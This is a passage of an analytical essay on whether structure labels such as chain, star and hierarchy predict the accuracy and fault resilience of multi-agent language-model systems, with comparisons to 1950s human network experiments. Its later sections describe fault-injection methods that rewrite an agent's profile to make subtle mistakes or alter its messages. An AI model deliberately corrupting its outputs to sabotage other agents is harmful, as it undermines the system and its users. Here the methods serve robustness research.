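# Do structure labels predict the performance and robustness of multi-agent language-model systems?

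## Structure labels and what it means for one to predict

A multi-agent language-model system is a program in which several language-model agents exchange messages to solve a task. In *ST-EVO* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each agent has four parts: a language model, a profile (standing instructions that set its role), tools, and a state, which holds its memory of the conversation. Five agents can run on the same model and still do different work because their profiles assign them different roles, such as planning, writing code or checking that code.

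Developers commonly sort multi-agent systems by structure. In a chain, work passes from agent to agent in sequence, as in MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems that imitate the departments of a software company. In a tree, a chief agent splits the task among agents below it. In a star, one central agent assigns work to the rest; Wu and colleagues put AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations among agents, in this class. In a fully connected system, every agent can write to every other. These names are structure labels. They are attractive because the operator chooses the structure in a configuration file and so knows the label before running the system. If the label also predicted how accurate the system will be, how adding agents will affect it, and how well it will withstand a faulty agent, a designer could learn all three without running the system.

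### Links, rules and roles

A structure label describes, at most, a topology, which is the graph of which agents can send messages to which. A chain links each agent to the next, and a star links one central agent to each of the others. Both are trees, meaning connected graphs without loops. A tree of n agents always has n − 1 links, so a chain or star of five agents has 4. A fully connected system links every pair of agents, which takes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 for five agents.

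With five agents, density, the share of possible links that exist, is 0.4 for the chain, the star and the tree, and 1 for the fully connected system. The chain and the star differ in distance. A message from one end of the chain to the other crosses 4 links, while a message in the star needs at most 2.

"Hierarchical" and "flat" are looser labels that describe agents' roles as much as the links between them. A hierarchical system has agents with authority over others, usually an orchestrator that assigns work and combines the results. A flat system has no such agents. Two systems can have the same star-shaped graph even if the central agent gives orders in one and only collects answers in the other.

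The graph also leaves out when the agents act and how their outputs become one answer. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by three components: a communication graph, an activation schedule and an aggregation mechanism. Its example is a hiring pipeline with a résumé screener, an HR assistant and a hiring manager. The screener can write to both of the others, and the assistant and the manager can write to each other. The schedule is screener, assistant, manager, assistant, manager, and the manager's last response is the decision. If the pipeline stopped after three turns, the link from manager to assistant would go unused, although the graph would be the same.

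The schedule is part of the protocol, which sets who speaks when, for how many rounds, and what each agent can read. The aggregation rule may be a majority vote, a judge's decision, or the last speaker's answer.

Two further papers describe how a running system can differ from its graph. *MESA* (2026), a study of which communication channels matter most for security, notes that a declared topology specifies only which communications are possible, while routing decisions and the task determine which messages reach the final output. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) adds that agents in a shared environment may all observe its full state, so agents in a sparse star can be as well informed as those in a dense network.

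Its experiments are designed to isolate topology by keeping the model, prompts and stopping criteria fixed and letting agents communicate only with direct neighbours. But the maximum number of rounds is 2D + 1, where D is the longest distance between two agents in the graph, to give information time to spread. A five-agent chain may therefore take 9 rounds, a star 5 and a fully connected system 3. This choice is sensible, but it means that changing the graph can also change the round limit.

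### What different studies call a chain

This matters mainly because researchers attach different protocols and aggregation rules to the same label. Even "chain", which looks like the simplest structure, is used in very different ways.

Chataigner and colleagues connect five agents in a "chain" in which each agent receives only the decision and justification of the one before it, and the last agent decides. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a "chain", but each agent receives the answers of all earlier agents, and all of them vote at the end. With five agents, the second kind of chain has 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 directed links, compared with 4 in the first. With the 20 agents in the second study's full pool, it would have 190 instead of 19.

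In *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying cooperation in game-like worlds, the agents in a chain speak in order, and each broadcasts to all that follow. (One list in the appendix has each agent broadcasting to "all other agents", which would double the links, but the caption of the accompanying diagram limits it to those that follow.) Each agent forms its own plan and then acts on it, so there is no final answer.

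A fourth usage appears in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026), which describes a "complete graph" where every pair of agents has a link, all links run forward in a fixed order, and the last agent combines what came before. The calibration study's chain has the same ten links, although "chain" normally refers to a sparse structure and "complete graph" to the densest one.

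| Study | Its label | What each agent receives | Directed links among five agents | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chataigner and colleagues | chain | the previous agent's response | 4 | last agent |
| Huang and colleagues | chain | all earlier answers | 10 | vote of all agents |
| Yang and colleagues, COOP² | chain | all earlier messages | 10 | separate plans, joint score |
| *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* | complete graph | all earlier messages | 10 | last agent |

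These differences matter for resilience, meaning how little performance falls when a fault enters the system. A faulty agent at the end of the chain determines the outcome alone in *Corrupting Ties*, but in the calibration study it has one vote among many, and no later agent reads its answer. The label "chain" alone does not distinguish these cases.

Stars differ as well. The central agent of Chataigner and colleagues answers first, the four others respond to it, and the centre then decides, so an early mistake at the centre reaches everyone. In the "hub-spoke" system of Huang and colleagues the outer agents answer independently, the hub reads their answers and adds its own, and all vote; a mistake at the hub reaches nobody. "Mesh" means that each agent receives three of the other four responses in *Corrupting Ties*, and that it receives all of them in the calibration study's "full mesh"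 debate. As for debate, Wu and colleagues list a system called LLM-Debate among those without explicit communication, whereas the attention-steering paper treats LLM-Debate as fully connected over time, since every agent reads all the answers from the previous round. (They cite different debate papers, which may account for part of the disagreement.)

The lists of labels do not match across papers. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), which is about diagnosing failures in these systems, adopts the labels layered, centralized, decentralized and shared message pool. *MESA* uses chain, ring, hub, hierarchical, hybrid and mesh. *MESA*'s list has no obvious counterpart to the shared message pool, from which any agent may read.

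### Three strengths of claim

"Structure predicts performance" can mean several things. The weakest claim is an association, meaning that systems with different labels scored differently in one experiment. A stronger claim is that the labels rank systems, so that the order found in one experiment also holds for tasks, models or team sizes that the experiment didn't include. The most demanding claim is that the label has predictive value, meaning that learning it reduces errors on new cases for a forecaster who already knows the model, the task and the single-agent baseline (the score of one agent doing the whole task alone).

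The COOP² experiments show how an association can fall short of a ranking. Their main environment is a grid world in which agents gather resources and craft tools, working towards a diamond. Wood is worth 1 point and a diamond 80, and the harder resources need two or three agents to collect them at the same moment. Yang and colleagues compared agents working individually without communication, a centralized team with a leader, and a chain. They ran each combination of structure, model and team size five times, under a limit on real time, so that time spent on discussion left less for action. The mean scores were:

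| Model | Agents | Individual | Centralized | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 | 146.8 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 86.8 | 141.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 | 32.6 | 50.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 691.4 | 230.4 | 34.6 |

Label and score are associated in each row. Yet for two of the three models, the order of individual and centralized teams reverses between three agents and six, with the model and the environment unchanged. These reversals are only suggestive, because there were just five runs and the spread between them is wide. The figure of 146.8, for example, has a standard deviation of 141.6. Of the four gaps that make up the two reversals, only the one for six Llama agents is large relative to the spread (50.8 against 32.6, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 8.0).

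The chain ranks last in every row, but that ranking depends on the measure. Agents in chains spent much of their time waiting for one another and completed fewer steps, but the Llama chains scored higher per step than the other Llama teams at both sizes. The choice of model also made a larger difference than the choice of structure in much of the table. For example, three GPT-5.4 agents in their worst structure outscored three agents of either smaller model in their best structure.

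Predictive value is harder to test, because it requires comparing forecasts made with and without the label. Huang and colleagues came close to this when they had a judge model estimate the probability that a panel's answer was right. Adding a description of the topology raised the judge's AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one) from 70.6% to 71.3%, which is less than the variation between runs. But the judge was also given the agents' answers, which are not available when forecasting in advance, and it may have made poor use of the information in the label.

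### The same chain with different results

A small model makes it clear why a label can fail to rank systems even when everyone agrees on the graph. Take the strict kind of chain, in which each agent receives only its predecessor's message. If the message is correct, the agent spoils it with probability e. If it is wrong, the agent repairs it with probability r. Let a be the probability that the message is correct on arrival. After the agent has handled it, that probability is

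a′ = (1 − e)a + r(1 − a).

Accuracy stops changing when agents corrupt as many correct messages as they repair wrong ones, so ea = r(1 − a). Solving for a gives a long-run accuracy of r/(r + e). Each agent multiplies the remaining distance from that value by 1 − e − r, so the first agent's output matters less as the chain grows.

Suppose the first agent is right 80% of the time and every later agent spoils one correct message in ten. Two chains that differ only in their repair rate then go separate ways:

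| Repair rate | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Extra agents reduce accuracy in the chain with the low repair rate and increase it in the chain with the high repair rate. The break-even point is r = 0.4, where long-run accuracy equals the chain's initial 80%. The two chains differ even more in resilience. If the first of five agents is always wrong, accuracy falls from 62% to 30% in the low-repair chain but by less than one percentage point in the high-repair chain. The faulty agent's position also matters. If the fourth agent is always wrong instead, only the fifth can repair the error, so the final accuracy equals r, which is 10% in the low-repair chain and 60% in the high-repair chain.

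This recurrence has some experimental support, but for a single model reconsidering its own answer, not for a chain of agents. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind COOP², derived the same equation, with a "confidence level" equal to 1 − e and a "critique score" equal to r. They estimated both values from one round of asking a model the question again, then used them to predict later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds on eight models and eight datasets. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same point, as the equation implies. The models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are now old, and newer ones will have other values of e and r. The derivation also assumes that each round receives only the previous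 answer, so it does not apply to "chains" in which agents read everything said before.

The rates vary a great deal with the task. In Huang and colleagues' chain, 6% of agents that had been right on their own became wrong on school arithmetic problems, and 55% of those that had been wrong became right. On questions built around common misconceptions, the figures were 32% and 9%. These figures compare each agent with a separate run without communication, and some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so they are not e and r per step. Still, the balance between spoiling and repair reversed from one task to the other, although the label was the same.

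### Votes, shared errors and trees

The aggregation rule can matter as much as the links. Let five agents, each right 80% of the time, answer a yes-or-no question independently and take a majority vote. At least three of them are right with probability

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If five agents with the same 80% reliability form a chain in which each does a different step of the task and every step must succeed, the chain succeeds with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. In terms of the earlier model, this chain has a spoiling rate of 0.2 and no repair. The label "chain" therefore fits systems with success rates of 33%, 62% and 86%, all of which start with an agent that is right 80% of the time.

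The 94% for the vote assumes that the agents err independently. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models shared failures with a correlation ρ. With probability ρ the agents are all right or all wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. For the five voters, this gives an accuracy of 0.8ρ + 0.94(1 − ρ), which is about 87% when ρ = 0.5 and 80%, the same as one agent, when ρ = 1. Five copies of one model with one prompt may have a higher ρ than the diagram of five separate boxes suggests.

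Liu and colleagues go on to show that a tree can succeed or fail in the same way. They argue that a tree is useful because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many answers a single central agent can read directly. If the window holds W tokens and each message takes m, the centre of a star can read at most W/m messages, while each agent in a tree has to read only those of the few agents directly below it. If the window were unlimited, central aggregation would lose no information and the tree would have no advantage.

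A tree also loses information at each level, because agents compress their results into short messages. For a yes-or-no question, the agents' edge over chance can be written as μ, scaled so that 55% accuracy gives μ = 0.1. When μ is small, a majority vote over three independent answers raises the edge to about 1.5μ. Imperfect messages reduce the edge to γμ before the vote, where γ is 1 for perfect transmission and 0 for noise, so each level multiplies the edge by about 1.5γ. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 1.35 and a weak edge grows with each level. If γ is 0.6, the factor is 0.9 and accuracy falls toward chance as the tree gets deeper. The threshold is γ = 2/3, where one message in six arrives reversed. Shared errors raise this threshold, because voting helps less when agents make the same mistakes.

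Liu and colleagues checked this boundary in synthetic simulations that satisfy their own assumptions, so the result applies to a mathematical tree and does not show which side of the boundary any real system falls on. To find out, they propose estimating γ by having one agent encode a result in a fixed-length message and another decode it, and estimating ρ from how often pairs of agents fail on the same tasks.

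## Communication networks in human groups

In the late 1940s, psychologists began using groups of students to test whether the shape of a communication network determines how well a group works. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at MIT, had proposed ways of measuring a person's position in a network, and he set out the research programme in *Communication Patterns in Task-Oriented Groups* (1950). The best-known experiment from the programme is in Leavitt's doctoral thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), which became a journal article in 1951. Leavitt gave the same puzzle to groups of five connected in four different ways.

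### Five people and six symbols

Each of the five group members received a card showing five of six possible symbols. Each card lacked a different symbol, so exactly one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it. The members sat around a table with partitions between them and could communicate only by pushing written notes through slots. The experimenter decided who could write to whom by blocking some of the slots. A member who believed he had the answer threw a switch, and the trial ended when all five had done so, whether or not they were right.

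Leavitt recruited 100 MIT undergraduates and divided them into 20 groups, with five groups for each network. Each group solved 15 puzzles in about fifty minutes, and members were told they were competing with other groups on speed.

In the circle, each member had two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link removed. The wheel is now usually called a star. In the Y, the central member had three neighbours, one of whom relayed messages to and from the fifth person. The chain, the Y and the wheel are all trees and have the same density, so density cannot explain any difference among them. The circle has one more link than the others.

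Before running his experiment, Leavitt calculated the fewest messages that ideal group members would need. A group of n people needs at least n − 1 messages to bring all the information to one person and another n − 1 to send the answer back out. The minimum is therefore 2(n − 1), or 8 messages for five people, in any of the four networks.

The minimum time does differ between networks. Suppose that writing and delivering a message takes one unit of time and that each person can write only one message at a time. In the wheel, the four outer members can write to the centre simultaneously, but the centre must then write four separate answers, so the wheel takes at least 5 units. The circle can finish in 3 units if neighbours swap information in the right order, though this takes 14 messages. If these minimum times determined actual speed, the circle should have been the fastest network.

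It was nowhere near the fastest. The table gives averages over the five groups in each network:

| Measure | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial, in seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last 8 trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Errors never corrected | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
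| Enjoyment of one's job, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Leavitt did not think he had really tested the networks for speed, because groups in the same network varied so much. On the last trial, for example, chain groups took from 28 to 220 seconds. The only statistically significant difference in speed was between the circle and the wheel, when comparing each group's fastest trial. Groups also spent much of every trial writing and passing notes, and the time this took had little to do with the network.

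The difference in the number of messages is clearer. Every wheel group solved at least one puzzle with the minimum of 8, while the best circle group used 16. But in a further experiment, reported in a footnote in the thesis, groups had an incentive to save messages instead of time, and both the circle and the chain reached the minimum. The circle groups had therefore sent extra messages because they were in a hurry and had no agreed procedure, not because the circle required them.

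### How errors spread and who could catch them

The Y groups made the fewest errors. The wheel, the most centralized network, averaged no fewer errors than the chain over all 15 trials. Most of the wheel's errors came from one group. Many participants had noticed that they could send the one symbol missing from their card instead of listing the five on it. The man at the centre of this group did not understand this, so he took the symbols he received for answers, threw his switch accordingly and passed the wrong answers on to everyone else. The confusion ended after a few trials, which is why the wheel did so much better in the last eight.

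In this group, adding up individual errors can also overcount mistakes. If the centre of a wheel misreads a note and sends out a wrong answer, the others will throw the wrong switch too, even though they reasoned correctly from what they were told. One mistake then counts as four or more errors. Leavitt called the original mistake a "real" error and the resulting ones "false", but he could not separate them in his data.

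Each wrong symbol in the puzzle is absent from exactly one card, so for any wrong answer, one member can see that it must be wrong. Whether the group recovers depends on whether that member objects and whether the objection reaches the others. Circle members sent an average of 4.8 messages per group pointing out an impossible answer, compared with 1.0 in the chain and the wheel and 0.4 in the Y. Circle groups corrected 61% of their errors, while chain groups corrected 37%.

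Leavitt suggested that people on the edge of a network see themselves as subordinates and accept whatever answer they are given, while people with several sources of information check what they receive. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. He wrote that the circle corrected a larger share of its errors than any other network, yet the averages in his table imply that the wheel corrected a larger share, 78%. The confused wheel group probably accounts for much of that figure, and with only five groups per network, a single group can change the ranking.

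The effect of position on satisfaction was much larger. The central members of the wheel rated their enjoyment at 97 out of 100, and the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 42.5. Of the 25 people in wheels, 23 said their group had a leader, and all 23 named the person at the centre. In the circle, only about half named a leader, and their choices were spread across different positions.

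### A measure in place of a label

To explain the order of the networks, Leavitt used a numerical measure, centrality, rather than their names. Bavelas had defined a member's centrality as the sum of all distances in the network divided by the sum of that member's distances to the others. In a five-person wheel, the centre's distances add up to 4 and each outer member's to 7. The total is 4 + 4 × 7 = 32, so the centre has a centrality of 8 and each outer member about 4.6.

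Leavitt then added up how far each member's centrality fell short of the most central member's. The sum is 0 for the circle, 7.4 for the chain, 9.8 for the Y and 13.6 for the wheel. This order matches the networks' order on messages and satisfaction, but not on errors, where the Y made the fewest.

He had predicted that the most central person would become the leader, and this held. But he chose centrality to explain the other differences after seeing the results, and four networks can be ranked in only 24 orders, so it is easy to find a measure that fits. A better test is whether the measure predicts results for a network outside the original four. In a fully connected group everyone is equally central, so the index is 0, the same as for the circle. If centrality explains the differences, fully connected groups should behave like circles.

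### The network and the difficulty of getting organized

According to the thesis, an organization gives its members a structure but the members decide how to use it, which complicates any explanation based on the graph. Leavitt's wheel groups usually had a stable routine by the fourth or fifth trial, with information flowing in to the centre and answers flowing out. The Y and chain groups took longer to reach a similar routine. The circle groups never found one, and most of their members kept sending notes until an answer turned up. The circle groups could have appointed one member to collect the information, which would have given them the same 8-message procedure as a chain.

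Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance in Task-Oriented Groups*, tried to separate two possible effects of a missing link. It may slow the work itself, because information has to take a detour, and it may make it harder for members to agree on who should do what. Their groups had to gather information, use it to reach a decision, and pass the decision on to all members. They compared the wheel and the circle with a fully connected network, and between trials they let members write to one another about how to organize. The fully connected network has no missing links, so if a group using it is slow, there must be another reason.

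Wheel groups organized themselves easily, fully connected groups found it harder, and circle groups found it hardest. But groups that found an efficient division of labour worked about equally fast in all three networks, so most of the difference between the networks came from the difficulty of getting organized. The results also count against centrality as a general predictor, since the fully connected groups did better than the circles despite having the same centrality index.

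Even with more practice, the difficulty remained in at least one network. In *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, Shaw and Rothschild (1956) kept groups in the same network for several days. Groups in the star organized around the centre, and fully connected groups mostly settled into a pattern in which each member wrote to all the others. In a third network, the "slash", each member could write to several others but not to all, and these groups appeared completely disorganized.

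The fully connected groups also behaved differently in the two experiments. Many of Guetzkow and Simon's groups came to route their information through one member, while Shaw and Rothschild's groups mostly wrote to everyone. A researcher could not have predicted from the graph alone which of these a group would do.

### When the centre has too much to do

The wheel's advantage also depended on its central member having little to do. In the symbol task, that member only had to compare five short lists. Marvin Shaw reviewed later experiments in *Communication Networks* (1964) and found that centralized networks tended to be faster and more accurate on simple tasks, where members only had to collect information in one place. Decentralized networks tended to do better on more complex tasks, where members also had to process the information, for example by solving arithmetic problems.

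Shaw explained this partly by what he called saturation, the point at which a position has more messages to handle than its occupant can manage. In the wheel's minimum solution to the symbol task, the centre receives 4 messages and sends 4, and every other member sends one and receives one. In the circle's minimum solution, which takes 14 messages, each member sends or receives between 5 and 6 on average. The circle takes more work in total but spreads it evenly. The extra messages are wasteful if each takes only a moment to read, but if each demands several minutes of thought, the other four members of the wheel have to wait for the centre.

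Shaw's second explanation, which is close to the one in Leavitt's thesis, was that people work better when their position gives them some independence. The two explanations lead to different predictions for groups whose members don't mind being told what to do. Saturation would still slow these groups down, but a lack of independence would not.

The review suggests that a designer could choose a centralized network for simple tasks and a decentralized one for complex tasks, though it does not show that one structure is best overall. To apply this rule, the designer has to know which tasks count as complex before seeing the results. The word "complex" only loosely describes what matters for saturation, which is how much work each incoming message creates for the centre.

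### Searching for a better solution

In these experiments, a group that had pooled its information could tell that it had found the answer. In many other problems, such as designing an engine, a team may have a good solution without knowing whether a much better one exists. Later researchers used problems of this kind and reached opposite conclusions about which networks are best.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied the question with a computer simulation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their agents followed simple rules and were not language models. Each agent's solution was a string of zeros and ones, and how much each digit added to the score depended on some of the other digits. Such a problem has many local peaks, which are solutions that no single change can improve even though better ones exist. In each round, an agent copied the best of its neighbours'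 solutions if it scored higher than its own. Otherwise the agent tried changing one digit and kept the change if the score improved.

Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run. In a fully connected network, everyone soon copied the best early solution, so the whole group got stuck on the same local peak. In a sparse network, good solutions spread slowly, so agents elsewhere had time to find something better. The slow network had this advantage only on complex problems, because agents cannot get stuck on the wrong peak when there is only one.

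To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that one of 16 agents has found a decent solution, and that every other agent copies it as soon as a neighbour has it and then stops exploring. Each agent still exploring has a 1% chance per round of finding something much better. In a fully connected network, all the others copy in the first round and exploration ends. In a ring, only two more agents copy in each round, so the rest make 13 + 11 + 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 49 further attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39%. However, the decent solution takes 8 rounds to reach everyone in the ring, compared with one in the fully connected network.

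Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tested the idea on people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a map for oil. In each round, a player chose a location, learned what it earned, and could see the choices and earnings of three other players. The map's main peak was hard to find. This kind of problem was supposed to favour inefficient networks, in which information takes many steps to travel from one player to another, but groups in efficient networks did better.

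The two results conflict less directly than they appear to, because "efficient" refers to a different change to the graph in each study. The simulation compared sparse networks with a fully connected one, so it varied density along with distance. In the experiment with people, every player had exactly three neighbours and every network had 24 links, a density of 0.2. The networks differed only in how those links were arranged, so the experiment did not test whether the same players would have done better or worse with fifteen neighbours each.

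People also behaved differently from the simulated agents, which always copied a better solution when they saw one. Mason and Watts explained their result by the players' decisions about when to copy and when to explore, which depended partly on the network and partly on how much a player stood to gain. The calculation above depends mostly on the assumption that agents always copy. If some agents keep exploring after they have seen a good solution, a fast network no longer ends the search.

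In *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance* (2016), Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic ran simulations that varied the network and the agents' copying rule separately. Inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best solution among their contacts, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common one.

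The likely reason is that copying the most common solution already slows the spread of new ones. A new solution held by one agent is rarely the most common among anyone's contacts, so it doesn't take over at once, even in a dense network. A slow network then adds delay to a group that already has plenty of variety, and it can leave different neighbourhoods stuck with different mediocre solutions. Barkoczi and Galesic also found that copying the best member worked best on simple tasks, while following the majority in a small sample of contacts worked best on complex ones.

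This is the clearest case in the human and simulated work where the ranking of networks depends on something outside the graph. The networks are the same in both conditions, but their ranking reverses when the agents follow a different copying rule. Sparsity therefore helps forecast a network's performance only if the forecaster also knows that rule.

### From people to language models

Some of these findings should hold for language-model agents because they don't depend on psychology. Five agents that each hold one necessary fact still need at least 8 messages before all of them know the answer. A misreading by the agent at the centre of a star can still reach everyone, and an agent that could refute it still needs a way to get its correction to the others. Saturation has a close counterpart in the central agent's limited context window, and reading more messages takes more time and tokens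 even before the window is full.

The findings about organization are less likely to carry over to language-model systems. Leavitt's students had to discover a procedure by trial and error, and the wheel helped because it made one procedure obvious. In a language-model system, the developer usually writes the procedure into the protocol. If the difficulty of getting organized caused most of the difference between human networks, much of that difference should disappear when agents are told at the start who collects the information and who waits. The difference could reappear in systems that leave agents to divide the work themselves, but those agents would improve from one task to the next only if the system saved what they learned.

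The comparison with human groups also assumes similar motivation, which is doubtful. Leavitt calculated his theoretical minimums for members who were "idealized and standardized automatons, both rational and imperturbable". He expected real students to do worse, partly because those with nothing to decide would be bored or resentful. There is no reason to assume that a language model at the edge of a star reacts this way. It may well defer to the centre, particularly if its profile describes it as an assistant, but then the cause is the wording of the profile, not the position in the graph. An experiment that changed both together could not separate their effects.

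The biggest difference between the human experiments and language-model systems may be the task. In the symbol experiments, nobody could solve the puzzle alone, so participants had to communicate. When a panel of language models answers an exam question, each agent typically has the whole question and may be able to answer it without help. When agents don't need to pool information, the network determines how they influence one another's answers, which is closer to the copying problem in the search studies.

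However, those studies assume that the agents start with different solutions for a slow network to preserve, and several copies of one model may begin with the same idea. The search studies also let each agent see how well its neighbours' solutions score. When the task is to write a program that can be tested, agents can see such scores and copy the best solution. With an exam question, nobody sees the score until the end, so an agent can only go by the arguments or by how many others agree. If the simulations are a guide, sparse networks would have a better chance on the programming task and dense ones on the exam question, even with the same model and the same graphs. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the network and the visibility of scores separately, and gives the agents different starting points.

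## The finding that hierarchical systems resist faulty agents best

The best-known evidence that a structure label predicts resilience in language-model systems comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the calibration study). They made one agent produce errors in each of six existing systems and measured how far the scores fell. Scores fell least in hierarchical systems and most in chains, which the paper calls linear systems. The paper recommends hierarchical structures to designers.

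### Six systems and one faulty agent

The three labels come from management science. In a linear system, messages travel one way, written A → B → C. In a flat system all communication is mutual, A ↔ B ↔ C. A hierarchical system combines the two, A → (B ↔ C). Two systems represent each label:

- Linear: MetaGPT has five agents with the roles of a software company, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester.
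- Flat: in Camel a "user" agent and an "assistant" agent take turns to speak, and in SPP a single model plays two to five personas.
- Hierarchical: in MAD two agents debate and a judge decides, and AgentVerse recruits a team of experts, including a solver who proposes an answer and a critic who checks it.

The systems worked on up to four tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and CIAR has 50 arithmetic questions with a hidden trap. Huang and colleagues drew 100 sentences from CommonMT, all in Chinese and easy for a translator to misread without common sense. FairEval has 80 pairs of chatbot answers, and the system must pick the answer in each pair that human judges preferred. All agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models.

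The experiments used two methods to make an agent faulty. With AutoTransform, a language model rewrites the agent's profile so that the agent still appears to do its job but makes subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages after it has written them, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. The other agents received no warning in either case.

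A fair comparison of resilience needs the same amount of error in each system, and rewriting agents' profiles does not ensure this. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 agents to put errors in 20% of their lines of code, the agents put them in fewer than 2% on average, and the share varied widely. A system can therefore look resilient under AutoTransform because its faulty agent made few mistakes. Altering messages controls the amount of error much better, so the results from that method are better evidence.

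### Several figures for the same result

In the main result, hierarchical systems lose an average of 5.5 points, flat ones 10.5 and linear ones 23.7. Each figure is the average of four losses, one for each combination of model and fault method. The losses below are calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix, with each loss as a share of the fault-free score in parentheses.

| Model and fault method | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
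|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten profile | 17.4 (31.2%) | 10.4 (19.2%) | 6.4 (12.1%) |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 17.4 (31.2%) | 14.1 (26.0%) | 4.9 (9.2%) |
| GPT-4o, rewritten profile | 37.1 (55.2%) | 10.6 (15.7%) | 7.0 (10.3%) |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 23.0 (34.3%) | 7.0 (10.4%) | 3.8 (5.6%) |
| Average loss in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The paper's conclusion gives relative losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems. These figures are for GPT-3.5 only, one for each fault method, so they don't contradict the 5.5. The abstract compares 9.2%, 26.0% and 31.2%, all three from the row for GPT-3.5 with altered messages. An earlier wording of the conclusion has 23.6% and 22.6%. Hierarchical systems had losses of about that size on programming alone, where altered messages lowered their performance by 23.5%.

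Hierarchical systems rank first and linear systems last in all four rows. With GPT-4o, the gap between hierarchical and flat systems is modest, at 3.6 points for rewritten profiles and 3.2 for altered messages. Most of the spread in the headline averages comes from the linear systems, especially their 37-point loss with GPT-4o.

The four rows all involve the same six systems, so they are not four independent confirmations. A test of whether labels predict resilience has to count systems, and there are only two per label. If labels had nothing to do with resilience, the two hierarchical systems would still be the two most resilient of the six by chance one time in 15.

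### Does the label fit the system?

With so few systems, it matters whether each is a good example of its label. Camel is a doubtful example of a flat system. Its instructions tell the user agent always to give orders and the assistant never to do so, which makes the user agent a small orchestrator. Huang and colleagues class the user agent as a higher-level distributor of tasks elsewhere in the paper. SPP is a stranger choice, because one model writes the parts of all the personas, so there are no separate agents for a topology to connect.

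MetaGPT is labelled linear, but in the version Huang and colleagues adapted to tasks other than programming, work can apparently go back as well as forward. A reviewer can reject the work and list corrections, and the engineer's instructions have a place for earlier results and their evaluation.

The debate system, MAD, has a member with authority, but its crucial information runs from the debaters to the judge, whereas the one-way arrow in the hierarchy diagram runs from the leader to the two other agents. The hierarchy diagram also links all three pairs of agents if the leader, A, writes to both B and C, while the flat diagram leaves A and C unconnected. The hierarchical structure then has a density of 1 and the flat one 0.67, so someone who saw only the graphs could attribute the difference in resilience to the extra link.

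### Programming counts for more under two of the labels

Faults reduced programming scores the most. Averaged over both models and both fault methods, the drop was 22.6 points for programming, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for text evaluation and 4.7 for translation. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only the programming task, while the other four systems ran all four tasks.

The averages by structure and by task agree only if each pairing of a system with a task counts once. The linear label then has five pairings, four for MetaGPT and one for Self-collaboration. The flat label also has five, and the hierarchical label has eight. Each label has two programming pairings, so programming, the task that faults harm most, makes up 40% of the linear and flat averages and 25% of the hierarchical one.

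For GPT-3.5 with altered messages, the published scores are detailed enough to correct for this by counting programming as a quarter of the average under every label. The linear loss then falls from 17.4 to 14.4 points and the flat loss from 14.1 to 9.7, while the hierarchical loss stays at 4.9. The ranking doesn't change, but the gap between flat and hierarchical shrinks from 9.2 points to 4.9. Outside programming, that gap almost disappears. The hierarchical systems lost 1.2 points, compared with 2.4 for Camel (flat) and 9.4 for MetaGPT (linear).

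Huang and colleagues report programming scores for each system with GPT-3.5. They added either bugs that make the code return wrong results or syntax errors that stop it from running.

| System | Label | Faulty agent | No fault | Bugs | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
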